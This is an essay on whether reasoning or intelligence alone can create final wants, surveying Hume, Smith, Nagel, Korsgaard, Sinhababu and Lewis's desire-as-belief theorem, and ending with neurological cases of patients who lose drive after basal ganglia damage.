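# Can Intelligence Learn to Want? Innate Urges and Reflective Preferences

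## What does it mean to want something, and what is in dispute?

Wanting is the state of mind that moves a creature to change the world rather than just describe it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about where wants come from, and more recently so have psychologists and neuroscientists. They disagree about whether an intelligent enough mind could reason its way to caring about something, or whether all caring grows out of innate drives such as hunger. A related dispute is about the common feeling that some of our wants are our own while others are imposed from outside.

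A prisoner on hunger strike for political freedom wants to eat, and she also wants to keep fasting. Asked how both can be true, she would say that the wish to eat comes from her body and the wish to fast comes from her reason. Many people in her place would probably say the same.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain produces motivation, compares the hunger striker with someone who is both very hungry and very sleepy. That person cannot eat and nap at once, and will probably do whichever feels more pressing, without seeing the hunger as their real self and the sleepiness as an intruder. The hunger striker, by contrast, uses nearly all her foresight to serve the want she calls her own, which is to keep fasting. She may announce the fast in public so that giving up would shame her, or ask the guards to keep the food tray out of her cell. Her hunger, however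 sharp, is unlikely to lead her to plan like this to get food.

### Wants, ends and means

A want, or desire, is a state that disposes a mind to bring something about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes theories of this type as the most widely held. A person can have such a disposition without acting on it. In one of the entry's examples, Janet craves a mango but doesn't go out to buy one when there are none in the house. She still wants it, because she would get one if it were less trouble.

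The bare definition is too broad. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she does not want to. Philosophers therefore often add a belief to the definition, so that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This still seems too broad, because a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will end in a double fault may serve that way out of nerves, without wanting the fault. It also seems too narrow, because some people wish they had never been born, and no action could bring that about.

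Some rival theories identify a desire with a tendency to take pleasure in the thing desired, and others with the thing's seeming good. T. M. Scanlon ties desire to attention that keeps returning to the reasons in the thing's favour. In ordinary cases, these features occur together. If Nora wants tea, for example, she tends to make some, likes the idea of it and keeps thinking about it.

The definition of wanting affects how we state the dispute over reason. Some philosophers hold that judging an act to be good or obligatory can move a person who has no desire to do it. On the broad definition, a judgment that disposes someone to act has given that person a want. These philosophers therefore count as believing that reason can create wants, though they might prefer to say that people can act without them. They disagree with their opponents on either definition.

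A *final want* is a want for something for its own sake; philosophers often call it an intrinsic desire. An *instrumental want* is a want for something only as a means to something else. A commuter who has seen a forecast of rain wants an umbrella, but stops wanting it if the forecast changes. Most people, by contrast, want not to be in pain, whatever else that leads to. Many wants are held for both kinds of reason. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lie awake otherwise. His want still counts as final, because a person can want something for its own sake and for other reasons too.

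The encyclopedia also describes what philosophers call a realizer desire, which is easy to confuse with wanting a means to an end. For example, someone who wants to be tolerant may therefore want not to shout at a drunk who is singing under the window. Keeping quiet is an instance of being tolerant, rather than a way to become tolerant later. The hunger striker's want to fast could be either kind. If she fasts to make the government give in, the fast is a means, but if she mainly wants to defy her jailers, each refused meal is an instance of defying them. In both cases, she doesn't value an empty stomach for its own sake. The want whose origin is in question is the one for whatever she does value for its own sake.

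*Intelligence* is the ability to model the world, predict, reason and plan, whatever ends it serves. A driver who knows every back street can use that knowledge to get a patient to hospital or to get robbers away from a bank. This definition leaves open whether using the ability could ever give rise to a new end, because ruling that out would settle the main question by definition.

An *innate drive* is a built-in mechanism that makes some states attractive or aversive without prior learning. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander uses hunger as an example in *Willpower, Human and Machine*. Evolution gave him hunger, and he used his intelligence to work out that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. In the terms above, hunger is the drive, and the want to open the fridge is instrumental.

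### Urges and goals

An *urge* is a felt pull to do something now, and it can arise and persist against one's judgment. A meditator who has resolved to sit still can keep feeling the pull to scratch an itch even though she knows that scratching would achieve nothing. A *reflective preference* is a want that its holder endorses after considering it and can use to guide plans, such as the want for a secure old age that keeps someone paying into a pension for thirty years. Psychologists call a want *ego-syntonic* if a person regards it as her own and *ego-dystonic* if it feels like an intrusion. "Endorsed" and "unendorsed" are plainer words for these.

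An urge is an episode that someone feels, while an innate drive is a mechanism. Smokers feel strong urges to smoke, although nobody is born with a drive for cigarettes. People can also endorse their urges. Most people who feel hungry at noon, for example, are content to have lunch.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, drew a similar distinction between urges and goals. Urges are concrete emotional pulls that arise automatically, such as the pull of a steaming cup of cocoa. Goals are what people tell themselves they are aiming at when they deliberate and plan, such as exercising three times a week. She modelled this on the distinction between what people profess to believe and what they expect. A person can sincerely say they are good at chess yet avoid strong opponents, which suggests that some of their expectations do not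 match what they say. Similarly, a student called Joe can take pride in his determination to make something of himself, yet spend his study hours doodling and looking out of the window.

Salamon reported that she had seen several people conclude that goals like Joe's are a sham and only urges are real, and then try to live by urges alone, with bad results. In her example, a driver has a definite urge for the car not to be broken, but taking it for an oil change is never the most attractive thing to do at any given moment, so a driver without plans would never do it. The same problem arises with finding a job or learning a skill whose benefits come slowly.

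One reader objected that they lived more or less this way, and were the one in their family who took the cars for oil changes. Dirt underfoot or a full laundry hamper was enough to set off the urge to clean. But the reader admitted that they had no job, and that their parents gave them reasons to feel urges they would not otherwise have had. So the example overstates things a little. A well-placed cue can partly replace a plan, though somebody still has to place it.

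Salamon also denied that failing to act on an ideal shows that the ideal is fake. She pointed out that people are as bad at researching hospitals for their own treatment as for their parents', and nobody infers that they do not care whether they live. This fits the definition of a want as a disposition, since Joe can really want to make something of himself even if he acts on other wants most afternoons.

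A goal in Salamon's sense differs slightly from a reflective preference, because a goal is something a person professes, and people profess goals for many reasons. She describes Sheila, who lives on money borrowed from friends and insists that she wants a job but makes little effort to find one. Sheila has a goal, and she also has a reflective preference if something in her is disposed to bring the job about, but not if her talk of jobs serves only to reassure the friends who lent her money.

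### Three questions in one remark

When the hunger striker attributes one want to her body and the other to her reason, she takes a position on three separate questions, probably without realizing it.

She first implies that reasoning can create a final want. Reasoning uncontroversially creates instrumental wants. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and learns that it will rain can come to want an umbrella. The open question is whether a mind that starts with no relevant want could come to want something for its own sake through reasoning alone.

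She also leaves out another explanation of how she came to care about freedom. No newborn cares about political freedom, so she must have acquired the want, but a mind can acquire wants without reasoning its way to them. Whether a mind that already has some drives can *learn* to want new things is therefore a separate question, and the answer could be yes even if reasoning alone can't produce a want.

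The philosopher Timothy Schroeder's account of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, combines the two answers in this way. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother repeatedly appears just before it gets them. Through reward learning, the process by which good outcomes change what a creature pursues, the baby comes to want its mother there for her own sake, whether or not it has grasped that she is useful. If that is right, the baby has gained a new final want without any argument, through a process that could start only because it already wanted something.

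Someone can also answer no to both. Psychological hedonists believe that people have only one final want, for pleasure, and that it is innate. On their view, a football supporter who seems to want the team's victory for its own sake wants it only for the enjoyment. Most people find that hard to believe of themselves, but the position is consistent. Even if someone was not born with a want, however, it doesn't follow that she reasoned her way to it.

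The striker's remark also suggests a third idea, that hunger is a force reason has to hold down. Are urges stronger than reflective preferences, and harder to control? "Stronger" can mean at least two things here. On the usual philosophical definition, one want is stronger than another if the person would act on it when she believes she can satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. By that definition, a striker who leaves the tray untouched wants to fast more than she wants to eat, however hungry she feels. "Stronger" can also mean more intensely felt, and in that sense her hunger may well be the stronger want.

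Neither test is entirely satisfactory. A parent is readier to help a child when wide awake than when half asleep, but it would be odd to say that a sleepy parent cares less about the child. Timing also distorts the comparison. A person feels an urge while it is active, but can go months without thinking about a considered want, even one as modest as Ben's want for new skates. Comparing an urge at its peak with a preference that the person isn't thinking about is therefore unfair.

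How strongly an urge controls behavior is a separate question from whether reasoning can change it. The commuter stops wanting an umbrella when the forecast changes, but the meditator's itch persists after she learns that it is harmless. An urge like hers could be weak and still not respond to reasoning, so evidence about how often people give in to urges does not by itself show how far reasoning can change those urges.

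### Who answers what

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, denied that reasoning alone can create a final want, which is a want for something for its own sake. He thought people could use their beliefs only to work out how to get what they want. Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that a person's grasp of her duty can move her to act without any prior inclination. On the broad definition of a want, their view implies that reasoning alone can create a final want.

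Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the brain-research company Numenta, sides with Hume about intelligence, which he compares to a map with no destination of its own. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, he assigns emotions and basic behaviours to the midbrain, and intelligence chiefly to the neocortex, the large folded sheet on the outside of the brain. He told the interviewer Guy Kawasaki that the neocortex cannot move a muscle directly, so when someone decides to hold her breath, it has to signal other parts of the brain that can. Even so, Hawkins welcomes the prospect of the neocortex thwarting the older parts of the brain.

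Byrnes agrees that intelligence does not supply goals, and he holds that learning builds new wants on top of innate drives. He disagrees with Hawkins about the hunger striker because he thinks her love of freedom comes from innate drives, just as her hunger does.

Alexander is mostly concerned with control. He thinks that learning what a drive is for does not change what a person wants: he knows that evolution gave him a sex drive because it led to offspring, yet he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. In *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, he proposes that three processes compete to set a person's next action: a bias towards staying still, an instinctive pull towards whatever has brought reward before, and conscious reasoning about what would be best. The brain weighs them like evidence, and the other two often outweigh reasoning. A student can know why homework matters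 and still play computer games, because the games have always felt rewarding and the homework never has.

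## Can reasoning alone produce a new want?

Hume argued in a few pages of his *Treatise of Human Nature* that reasoning alone cannot create a want, and much of the later debate concerns one or another of his premises. He observed that people talk as if reason and passion fought for control of a person, and that they admire whoever lets reason win. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he set out to refute this view by proving that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. By "passion" he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger.

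### Hume's argument, step by step

Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, which works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, which infers from experience what causes what.

Mathematics alone does not motivate anyone to act. A merchant adds up his account with someone to find out what sum will settle his debt, and the total matters to him because of what paying it will do. So mathematics affects action only through beliefs about causes and effects.

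According to Hume, beliefs about cause and effect cannot motivate a person on their own. The prospect of pain or pleasure makes a person averse to a thing or drawn to it, and this feeling then spreads to whatever the person believes will cause or prevent that thing. Someone who dreads toothache, for example, comes to want a dentist's appointment because she believes it will prevent one. She used reasoning to connect the two, but she already dreaded toothache. If she were indifferent to both a cause and its effect, learning that one produces the other would not make her care about either. Since Hume thinks reason only discovers such connections, he concludes that it cannot by itself make her care about anything.

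Hume then argues that reason cannot oppose a passion. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason could supply one, it could also produce an action on its own, which he thinks he has already ruled out. Whatever resists a craving must therefore be another passion, often a calm one that people mistake for reason. This argument leads to his best-known line, that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

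Hume also argues that truth cannot contradict a passion, because a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world as being a certain way. When he is angry, he says, he is no more referring to something else than when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall. People can call a want unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a false belief or when they have picked means that won't work, and even then the mistake lies in the belief. That is why he could write that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

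Some parts of Hume's case are weaker than others. Anger seems to be about the world, since people get angry at someone about something, and a want for tea is plainly about tea. Critics also accuse Hume of begging the question when he divides reasoning into only two kinds. If there were a third kind, reasoning about what is worth doing, the merchant example would not show that it can't move people. *Hume's better argument for motivational skepticism* (2018) defends Hume by resting his case on the argument about contrary impulses instead. But that argument still needs the premise that reason cannot generate an impulse, which Hume infers in the *Treatise* from his earlier discussion of the two kinds of reasoning, so a defender has to support the premise in some other way.

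Later philosophers also separated two questions that Hume's claim combines. Weltman, in *Reason is the Slave to the Passions*, asks whether someone who doesn't care at all about her health or appearance could ever get herself to exercise, and whether someone who cares nothing for strangers has any reason to warn one who is about to fall off a cliff. Only the first question bears directly on where wants come from, because a person could have a reason to shout a warning without feeling any inclination to do it.

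### Beliefs fit the world, desires change it

Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) gave Hume's claim its best-known modern form, without the odd premise about anger. It relies on a contrast that philosophers call direction of fit. A belief has to fit the world, whereas the world has to change to fit a desire. Someone who sees that a window is open will normally stop believing that it is shut, but if she wants it shut, she will go on wanting that and be disposed to get up and shut it.

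The argument is that acting for a reason means pursuing a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and desires, unlike beliefs, are states of that kind. To act on the goal, the person also needs a belief about how to reach it. So every action requires both a desire and a belief.

A single state might be both a belief and a desire, so that believing an act to be right already included a push towards doing it. Smith argued that no state can have both directions of fit. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a good reply, which is that someone who believes racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. The belief and the want concern different things, so one state could be judged against the facts about wrongness while also pushing her to reduce racism. That leaves Smith with an appeal to economy, that psychology should explain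 action without such double states if it can. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, also doubts that the contrast between directions of fit can settle the dispute.

A bigger limitation is that the argument covers only what must be present when a person acts, not where the desire came from. Smith himself thinks that a rational person who comes to believe that an act is right can acquire a new desire to do it because of that belief. In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), the philosopher Neil Sinhababu accuses Smith of "betraying Hume to the Kantians", because if beliefs about reasons could create and remove desires, the passions would be the slaves of reason.

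### Where the chain of whys stops

Another argument for Hume's conclusion comes from repeatedly asking why someone wants something. The merchant wants to know the total so that he can pay his debt. He wants to pay it to keep his good name with suppliers, and he wants that so that he can go on trading and feed his family. These reasons can't go on for ever, and if they went round in a circle, nothing in the circle would be worth wanting for itself. He must eventually reach something that he wants for its own sake.

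The regress argument does establish that not every want can be instrumental, but it leaves open whether reasoning could have produced the want at the end of the chain. If someone asks the merchant why he wants his children not to go hungry, he may answer that hunger is bad for them. That is a belief, and the regress alone gives no reason to deny that it produced the want.

*Towards a Procedural Deontology* uses the regress against the Humeans, arguing that if every want a person reasons her way to needs an earlier want behind it, the chain of wants becomes hard to trace back. The Humean can reply that the chain ends in wants like thirst, which nobody reasoned their way to. That reply is fair for thirst, but it is less obviously right for a want such as political freedom, where the Humean has to say which earlier wants lie behind it.

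The biologist Daniel McShea argues more directly in *Machine wanting* (2013) that wants are physical things or events, whereas logic deals with propositions. Pure logic therefore cannot conclude with a want, and a machine that did nothing but logic would never want anything. McShea thinks that wanting requires a particular physical arrangement, in which a small entity moves about inside a larger field that steers it. The entity can stray and come back, as creatures pursuing a goal typically do. In people, the field would be neural, and the mechanism that generates behaviour would sit inside it.

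McShea is right that the conclusion of an argument is not a want, but it is not a belief either. "Socrates is mortal" is a proposition, while a person's believing it is a state of her brain. If this difference stopped reasoning from producing wants, it would also stop reasoning from producing beliefs, and people plainly acquire beliefs by reasoning. They can do so because their reasoning is itself a physical process that leaves them believing what they have inferred. McShea's point about logic doesn't rule out that the same process could also leave someone wanting something, though it does make clear that a mind would need a mechanism for this.

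### The prudent shopper

Thomas Nagel thought that reasons can produce wants, and prudence was one of his main examples. Philippa Foot described a simple case of prudence in which a man goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow, though he may not be hungry now. A Humean will say that he must have some present want, such as a want not to go hungry tomorrow, or the thought of tomorrow would not move him to act.

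In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel accepted that the man has such a want, but denied that it has to explain what he does. Nagel called desires that simply come over people, such as appetites, unmotivated. People arrive at motivated desires by deliberating, as when someone who wants a good time tonight decides that she wants to go to the cinema. Both sides agree that people have motivated desires, but disagree about whether these always depend on an unmotivated desire.

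Nagel argued that if a man shops for food because he believes it will save him from hunger tomorrow, it follows logically that he wants to avoid hunger tomorrow. We credit him with the want because the belief moved him, and the want need not have helped cause him to shop. Nagel hoped to show that other people's interests can move a person as directly as her own future interests can.

Foot and John McDowell both adopted the argument, and Jonathan Dancy extended it to all desires, so that on his theory desires play no causal part in action. Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks they all accepted a bad argument. Showing that one statement follows from another does not show what caused what. If rust brought down a bridge, it follows that there was rust in the bridge, but the rust still caused the collapse. Pigden argues that Nagel has at most refuted one weak argument for the Humean theory,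 and has not shown that the belief could have motivated the action on its own.

Differences between people suggest that reasoning alone cannot produce a new want. As Pigden says, the belief that there is ice cream in the fridge gives a person a reason to act only if they want ice cream. Similarly, two people can be equally sure that they will be hungry tomorrow, yet only one of them goes shopping. Nagel could call the other one irrational, but that criticism doesn't explain why the two act differently.

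Pigden gives an extreme example, a rational mantis from Mars who has a taste for human brains. If beliefs can motivate on their own, her knowledge that eating Pigden is wrong might stop her. If it doesn't, Nagel's followers can say that she was not really rational. That may be a sensible way to use the word "rational", but the mantis would still be just as good at predicting where to find prey, so she could be extremely intelligent and not care that eating him is wrong.

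Nagel also described a view that he did not adopt, which *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) examines. On this view, every action involves a desire, but desires can be rationally assessed just as beliefs can. A person could then reason about what to want. But this would give her new wants only if judging something to be worth wanting changed what she wants, and how it could do so still needs to be explained.

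### Korsgaard's charge against Hume

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks that Hume assumed what he had to prove. *Skepticism about practical reason* (Korsgaard, 1986) separates two doubts. Content scepticism is the doubt that reasoning can establish what to aim at, as opposed to how to get there. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reasoning can move people to act without a passion to start from. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism depends on content scepticism. If reasoning cannot establish any ends, it cannot move anyone towards them. If it can establish ends, someone who sees what she ought to do and remains unmoved may be irrational at that moment, so her lack of motivation is no evidence that she lacks a reason to act.

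Korsgaard describes a kind of failure that Hume left out. Hume allowed for mistakes about facts and about means, but a person can also want an end, know an obvious and easy way to reach it, and still do nothing, perhaps because of grief or illness. Hume would have to say that the person does not really want the end, or wants something else more. Korsgaard calls this true irrationality. She also imagines a being that could work out the means to its ends but never feel moved to take them. People are not like that, so even ordinary means-end action must require more than causal reasoning. And if people are disposed to act on reasons about means, it is not obvious why that disposition should be limited to means.

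Korsgaard agrees with Bernard Williams that a reason can move people only by drawing on motives they already have, but she denies that those motives must all be desires or existing ends. They could include a capacity to respond to reason itself, which every rational being would have.

Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that Korsgaard does not explain how reasons motivate people to act. She can explain why reasons sometimes fail to motivate, by pointing to grief or rage, but when they succeed, she says only that the person is rational. She defends this by comparing action with belief, since nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a rational person accepts the conclusion of a good argument. But accepting a conclusion does not make a body move, so the comparison does not explain how reasons lead to action.

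Russell uses the analogy of a flame held to something flammable. One can discover that the object failed to catch fire because it was damp without knowing how flames set things alight. He adds that Kant saw a fundamental problem here and tried to solve it with a kind of causation outside the world of experience, an idea that contemporary Kantians have generally abandoned.

Korsgaard seems right about the logic of Hume's argument. If someone believes that reasoning can establish ends, Hume's division of reasoning into two kinds gives them no reason to change their mind. But Korsgaard imagines a being that can predict and plan as well as anyone and is never moved to act by its plans. Such a being counts against the idea that intelligence is enough to produce action.

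### Does desiring consist in seeing reasons?

T. M. Scanlon ties wanting even more closely to reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his position, a desire that moves someone to act *is* a judgment about what she has reason to do. He also ties some desires to attention, and those involve reasons too. If Scanlon is right, it is easy to explain how reasoning creates wants, because someone who concludes that she has good reason to learn Portuguese is already close to wanting to learn it.

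Rats want to get away from cats, presumably without any notion of a reason. The encyclopedia presents this as a puzzle for theories that tie desire to goodness, and it seems at least as much of a problem for Scanlon. His account of attention also seems too narrow. In another of the entry's examples, Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game and notices people discussing the game, though their talk is no reason for the team to win.

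Sinhababu explains Scanlon's observations the other way round, with the want directing attention to the considerations in its favour. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie, and what looks delicious about it, because she already wants to eat. She pays no attention to the grain of the wooden table. Her want also makes the thought of getting the pie pleasant and the thought of missing it unpleasant, which we wouldn't expect from a judgment about reasons alone.

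Sinhababu's own theory is stricter than Smith's. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) accepts that every action needs a desire, and adds that reasoning can change a desire only if it has a desire among its premises. In his later version, reasoning creates a desire for something only by combining a desire for an end with a belief that the thing would make that end more likely, and it removes a desire only by breaking up such a combination. Reasoning therefore never creates or removes a final want. Sinhababu counts an instance of an end as a means to it, so his rule also covers wanting to keep quiet because keeping quiet is tolerant.

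He offers this as an empirical claim about human beings and thinks other possible minds could work differently. He takes cases that his opponents regard as counterexamples and argues that prior desires explain them better.

In one of these cases, from Stephen Darwall, a woman called Roberta learns of other people's suffering, feels shock and dismay, and forms a desire to help. Darwall holds that her beliefs produced this desire without the help of any earlier one. Sinhababu replies that her dismay is evidence that she was averse to suffering all along, because people feel displeasure when they learn of things they are averse to.

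The feeling of obligation looks harder for a Humean to explain. Suppose a teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning, and friends invite him to a party tonight. He may feel that he *has* to grade the papers and *wants* to go to the party. Philosophers from Kant onwards have taken this contrast as a sign that something other than desire moves him to keep his promise. Sinhababu says that an aversion moves him. The thought of facing the students empty-handed makes the teacher anxious, and he would feel relieved if they let him off. People feel the same kind of anxiety when they move away from a swarm of bees, and no moral belief explains it. Everyone needs aversions to explain that case, so the Humean has added nothing new, whereas his opponent has to add beliefs that move people by themselves.

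He also argues that prudence alone does not explain some differences in feeling. An investor who learns that some promising land is not for sale after all feels disappointed, while the person among the bees feels anxious, though both are looking after their own interests. A positive desire in the investor and an aversion in the person among the bees would explain the difference.

Roberta's dismay is good evidence that she is averse to suffering by the time she feels dismayed. It is weaker evidence that she was averse to it before she heard the news, because a belief that produced a new aversion might also produce the dismay. Sinhababu's stronger argument is that his explanation is simpler. It relies on aversions people already have, which are familiar from cases like the bees, while the alternative adds a process by which beliefs create aversions from nothing. This is a reason to prefer his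 explanation, but it does not prove that such a process never occurs.

### Lewis's theorem

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) imagines you voting on which of two candidates a philosophy department should hire. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you acted on a cold one, the desire to hire the best candidate.

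His opponent could accept this and add that the cold desire is just the belief that hiring Meane would be good. If so, an argument that changed someone's beliefs about what is good would thereby change what she wants. Lewis turned this idea into a formula to test it.

Let A be any proposition, such as "the town will build a bypass", and let A° be the proposition that A would be good. C stands for a person's credence, which is her degree of confidence that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. V stands for how strongly she desires something, on the same scale. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is that, for a rational person,

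V(A) = C(A°).

If she is 70 per cent confident that a bypass would be good, she desires it to degree 0.7.

Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Suppose that the person learns that the town will build the bypass. According to the thesis, she should now desire the bypass to the degree that she thinks it good *given* that the town will build it, which is written C(A° | A). By Lewis's assumption, this must be the same as her desire before she learned anything. So

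C(A° | A) = C(A°).

In other words, her credence that the bypass would be good has to be independent of whether the town builds it. But ordinary learning can destroy this independence. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that the bypass would be good and 0.5 that the town will build it, and the two are independent. A well-informed friend then tells her that at least one of these propositions is true, without saying which. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences, requires her to rule out the possibility that both are false and scale up her credences in the other three possibilities in proportion.

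| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds the bypass, and it would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The town builds the bypass, and it would not be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The town does not build it, but it would be good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| The town does not build it, and it would not be good | 0.25 | 0 |

Her credence that the bypass would be good has risen from 0.5 to 0.67. But her credence that it would be good *given* that the town builds it is still 0.5, because the friend's news ruled out neither of the possibilities in which the town builds it. The thesis now requires her to desire the bypass to degree 0.67, but together with Lewis's assumption it also requires her to desire it to degree 0.5. Lewis rejected the thesis because he was not prepared to give up Bayesian updating. The argument, a simplified version of his original proof, comes from his 1996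 paper *Desire as belief II*, reprinted as Lewis (1999).

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that the friend's news mixes a plain fact with a value judgment. They show that the thesis and Lewis's assumption are compatible if a person's credences about plain facts are independent of her credences about values, the thesis applies only to desires for plain facts, and she learns only plain facts. If facts and values are correlated in her mind, there is no reason to expect A to remain equally desirable after she learns it. For example, an athlete who is good at the high jump and poor at the 100 metres might prefer a standard of athleticism that favours high-jumpers. If he learned that he was going to run a fast 100 metres, he might prefer one that favours sprinters. So Lewis's argument works only when one of its premises is implausible.

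Bradley and Stefánsson go further in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), arguing that the assumption contradicts the decision theory Lewis used. On the standard interpretation of that theory, a proposition's desirability is how welcome the news would be that it is true. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day will not be excited to hear that she will. Desirability therefore shrinks towards neutral as a proposition becomes certain.

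Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis that we desire a thing to the degree that we believe it is good, because goodness itself comes in degrees. Suppose that two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good, and nearly certain that saving both would be good. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, but a credence already close to 1 can't double. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires a thing according to how good she expects it to be, and Bradley and Stefánsson show that a version of this idea is consistent with decision theory.

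Other critics try to avoid the proof's conclusion. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that Lewis holds the proposition "A is good" fixed while the person's credences change. If what counts as good depends partly on her own state of mind, that proposition can change when her credences do, and the proof fails. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues that if the thesis is true, credence in A° is actually the conditional credence that things turn out well given A. Learning A then could not make the two sides of the equation unequal.

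These repairs describe how a rational person's wants should match her beliefs about goodness, but they do not show that beliefs create desires. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that many Humeans would happily accept that the two should match. They might match because the beliefs produce the wants, or because rational people have a standing want for whatever is good. Lewis's theorem is a problem for one simple formula, but neither the theorem nor the replies to it settle where wants come from.

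### Starting from nothing and starting from something

The argument that reasoning cannot produce wants is strongest for a mind that can predict and plan but wants nothing. Knowing what leads to what would give such a mind no motive to pursue any of it. Korsgaard's reply does not show how such a mind could come to want something, because she relies on every rational being having the capacity to respond to reasons from the start. On the broad definition, a state that disposes a mind to do whatever it judges it has reason to do is a want, even if it does not feel like one.

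A mind without this capacity could still model the world and work out plans, so intelligence in that sense would not be enough to make it want anything. This would be true even if, as a Kantian could insist, the capacity is part of reasoning itself and a mind without it does not fully reason.

Hume's arguments, if they succeed, show that reasoning cannot be the only source of a want. But they leave open whether a mind that already wants something can reason its way to new wants that are not just for means to what it already wants. Ruling this out requires Sinhababu's stricter principle, which he defends as a claim about human psychology.

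Suppose a woman who wants to do what is right reads an argument about egg farming, becomes convinced that the suffering of hens matters, and now wants hens to suffer less. For her, helping hens is an instance of acting rightly, not a means to it. Sinhababu would still say that her new want depends on the older one, whereas Smith would allow that her belief could have produced the new want without the older one's help.

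Smith and Sinhababu would both expect the want to fade if she found a flaw in the argument. They would disagree if she kept the belief but lost her general concern for doing right. Sinhababu would expect her to stop caring about the hens, unless she also had some other aversion to their suffering. Smith would expect her to go on caring, as long as she was rational. Most cases in this debate are imagined, like hers, and do not show which prediction is correct.

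Even Sinhababu's principle covers only wants a person forms as the conclusion of reasoning. The same woman might come to care about hens because the argument led her to visit a farm, where the sight of the cages upset her. Or she might deliberately take up their cause because she felt her life lacked purpose. In either case, reasoning would have helped give her a new want, but it would have relied on feelings or wants she already had.

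## What does an intelligent mind do when its drives are missing?

Nobody has found a person who can predict and plan but wants nothing. The people who come closest have damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select and start actions. Some of them do well on intelligence tests but sit motionless for hours once the examiner stops talking. Their cases are the closest thing to a test of whether intelligence is enough for wanting, but the test is imperfect because the strokes and poisonings that cause this damage rarely impair only one ability.

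### Patients who stop acting

In 1981, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described what neurologists now call loss of psychic self-activation, or athymhormia, in a man with brain damage from a wasp sting. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) reported three patients with normal intellectual capacities whose inertia lifted when someone prompted them.

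Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, took a couple of strokes, stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few strong kicks would bring him up, but he made no effort until he saw his daughter coming to save him. He turned out to have two large brain tumours, one pressing on his basal ganglia. In the weeks that followed, he spent whole days in bed without getting bored. He never complained of hunger, though his wife said he would have starved if she had not intervened.

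*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning and who loved gardening and good food. After several tiny strokes in his basal ganglia, he lost interest in all of it. His memory was intact, his intellectual level was high, and he could still do some of his teaching as a routine. But in more than seven years of appointments, he never began a conversation with his neurologist. He sat in silence until the neurologist asked him something, then answered briefly and sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always said he had been thinking of nothing.

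Another of Habib's patients, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. A young woman from Corsica lay down under a beach umbrella and stayed there as the shade moved away, and her parents found her hours later with heavy sunburn. Scientific American describes what seems to be the same case and adds that she had felt the heat.

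These people are not depressed in the usual sense. The professor and the police officer reported no sadness or anxiety, and they had none of the gloomy thoughts typical of depression.

It is unclear how intact these patients' intelligence is. The professor did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person has to work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After 50 trials he had not found the first rule. His reasoning may have been worse than his other scores suggest, or he may not have bothered to come up with new guesses, since the test depends on the kind of initiative he had lost. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues also found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, was less active than other parts of the brain in scans of seven patients.

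One case helps separate poor reasoning from lack of drive. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. He woke from a 15-day coma inert and, by his own account, mentally empty. Three years later he was choosing films to watch, shopping regularly and dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference on a scale of motivation disorders had improved by about 75 per cent since the 15-month assessment, while his test scores had changed much less.

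| Test | Typical score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (reasoning with patterns) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence scale | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Card sorting: rules found | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
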